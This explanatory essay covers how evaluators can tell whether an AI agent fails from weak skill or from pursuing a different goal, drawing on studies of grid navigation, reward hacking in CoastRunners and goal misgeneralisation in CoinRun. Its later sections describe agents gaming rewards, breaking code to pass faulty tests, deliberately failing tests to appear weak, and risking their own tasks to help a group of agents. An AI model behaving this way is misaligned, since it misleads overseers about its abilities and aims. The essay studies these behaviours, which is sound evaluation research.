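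Even if the model had the skill, the score doesn't show what it was doing instead. It might have stopped measuring because its training rewarded short answers. This looks like weak effort if the goal is to build tall towers, but it could be the best choice for a goal that includes keeping the work short. Everitt and colleagues measured goal-directedness only towards the goal in the prompt, and they note that models may also have conflicting goals from training.

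The result depends heavily on what the model is compared with. Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, also tried to separate poor reasoning from wrong values, but for mathematics and coding they defined rational performance as a perfect score. A model that solves 60% of the problems then has a rationality gap of 40 points, whether or not it could have solved the rest. The gap shows how much room there is for improvement, but not whether the model is holding back.

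### Looking for the goal inside the model

A skill test can show that an agent can navigate, but not how it represented its surroundings when it made a wrong turn. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines observation with measurements of a model's internal activity. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, move one square at a time through grids with walls towards a goal square. They showed the model the whole grid and could calculate the best moves exactly.

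The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, as expected from limited skill. Arghal and colleagues then changed the grids without changing their difficulty, by reflecting them, rotating them or swapping the start and the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference. A model that tended to move right regardless of the goal should have done worse on reflected grids where the goal was on the left. The result is therefore good evidence that the model's moves depended on the goal's position.

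They also tested whether something else attracted the model. In some grids, it needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it always collected the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Only about 3% of its moves in these grids were wasteful, but 75% of the wasteful moves went towards the key. In a third set of grids, two paths to the goal were equally short and one of them had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key 67% of the time.

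These errors have a direction, which random slips wouldn't. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games. Whether this is a second goal or a habit is partly a question of wording, but an evaluator can measure its strength by moving the key further from the path and counting how many extra steps the model will take to reach it.

Arghal and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict what was in each square of the grid from the model's internal activity. The maps it produced were right for about 70% of squares, and usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on these maps. They take this as evidence that many of the failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness.

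This is plausible, but a wrong map will also make some wrong moves look right by chance. In the densest mazes, where usually only one of the four directions is best, the figure was 37%, compared with about 25% for picking a direction at random. Overall, about 87% of the model's moves were right on the real grid and 82.5% were right on the decoded maps. If the maps showed exactly what the model believed, we would expect the opposite. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to forcing a blurred map to give a single location each for the model and the goal.

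It is also uncertain whether the model uses the information that the researchers decoded. They replaced its internal activity with activity from a grid where the model or the goal was somewhere else. Its moves changed only when they did this in every layer at once and at particular points in the text. Changing a single layer at the points where they had read the maps had no effect. The maps may be a by-product of the process that chooses the moves and have no influence on it.

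### Whether the goal is in the agent or in the description

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such method can measure goal-directedness objectively. They say a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system it describes. For example, if a mouse in a maze walks to some cheese, its goal might be that piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or keeping the food away from another mouse. All of these descriptions fit, and a more detailed one can always be added.

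They also describe cases where the usual measures fail. If there is no cheese in the maze, every path is equally good for finding cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random does as well as possible. If there is a second mouse, a mouse that walks away from the cheese could be making a mistake or bluffing. Working out which requires a model of what each mouse expects the other to do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable.

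Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether a system's goal can be identified by looking inside it. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that systems can pursue the same goal in so many different ways that the goal can't be recognised from their internals.

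That conclusion seems too strong. Very different weights can produce the same behaviour, so comparing raw weights across separately trained networks is an especially hard way to find a goal. Arghal and colleagues instead read a single model's activity while it worked, and recovered at least a rough location for its target.

The broader objection is right that a goal depends on how it is described, but some descriptions are still better than others. "The mouse wants cheese" and "the mouse wants something yellow" both fit the first walk through the maze, but they predict different behaviour when the evaluator puts white cheese in one corner and a yellow block in another. There may always be finer distinctions to test, but the evaluator only needs to test those that matter. To protect a cheese shop, its owner needs to know whether the mouse eats cheese, not which brand it prefers. Rajcic and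 Søgaard themselves accept that the measures can be useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings.

### Two agents that were good at the wrong thing

A different goal is clearest when an agent fails at the intended task but shows obvious skill at another. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets, timing each turn to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored 20% more on average than human players.

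An evaluator who measured only progress round the course would have seen complete failure. Scoring the same behaviour by the game's points revealed the goal, because the agent beat human players on points, which a confused agent would not do. DeepMind (2020) explains that the points had made circling the best policy. The agent was therefore doing what its training rewarded, and the developers had made the mistake when they chose the reward.

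The second agent's reward matched its developers' intentions. CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent learned to reach the coin reliably. But getting the coin and getting to the end had earned the same rewards in training, so its success was consistent with having learned either goal.

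The researchers distinguished a different goal from a lack of skill by moving the coin to random places. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They counted a run as a failure of ability if the agent died or got stuck, and as pursuit of the wrong goal if it missed the coin but reached the end. This sorts failures better than a success rate does, because the agent needed skill to reach the end.

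A success rate on its own can wrongly suggest that an agent was often trying to succeed. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a similar agent got the coin in 59% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%, and the small difference could have come from better avoidance of monsters and lava. Di Langosco and colleagues used a more direct baseline, which was how often an agent would have run into an invisible coin. Their agent missed the real coin somewhat less often than this baseline implied, so the coin may have influenced it slightly.

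Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that placing coins at random within the last 20% of each level during training was enough to make the agent seek coins anywhere in a level. The original agent could therefore have learned to recognise and reach a coin, but its training gave it no reason to distinguish the coin from the end of the level.

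An evaluator can look for similar coincidences in an agent's training. If a programming agent has always earned its reward by passing tests with code that also worked, the evaluator can, for example, give it a job with a faulty test that only broken code can pass. Submitting working code that fails the test would suggest that the agent cares about working code, while deliberately breaking the code to pass would suggest that it cares about the test. If its code neither works nor passes, the evaluator learns little about its goal and should try an easier job.

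Scoring each agent alone can also hide a shared goal. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that some agents in a 2026 incident had risked failing their own tasks to help a group, which would count as plain failure in individual scores. An agent may also fail a test deliberately if it benefits from appearing weak or harmless.
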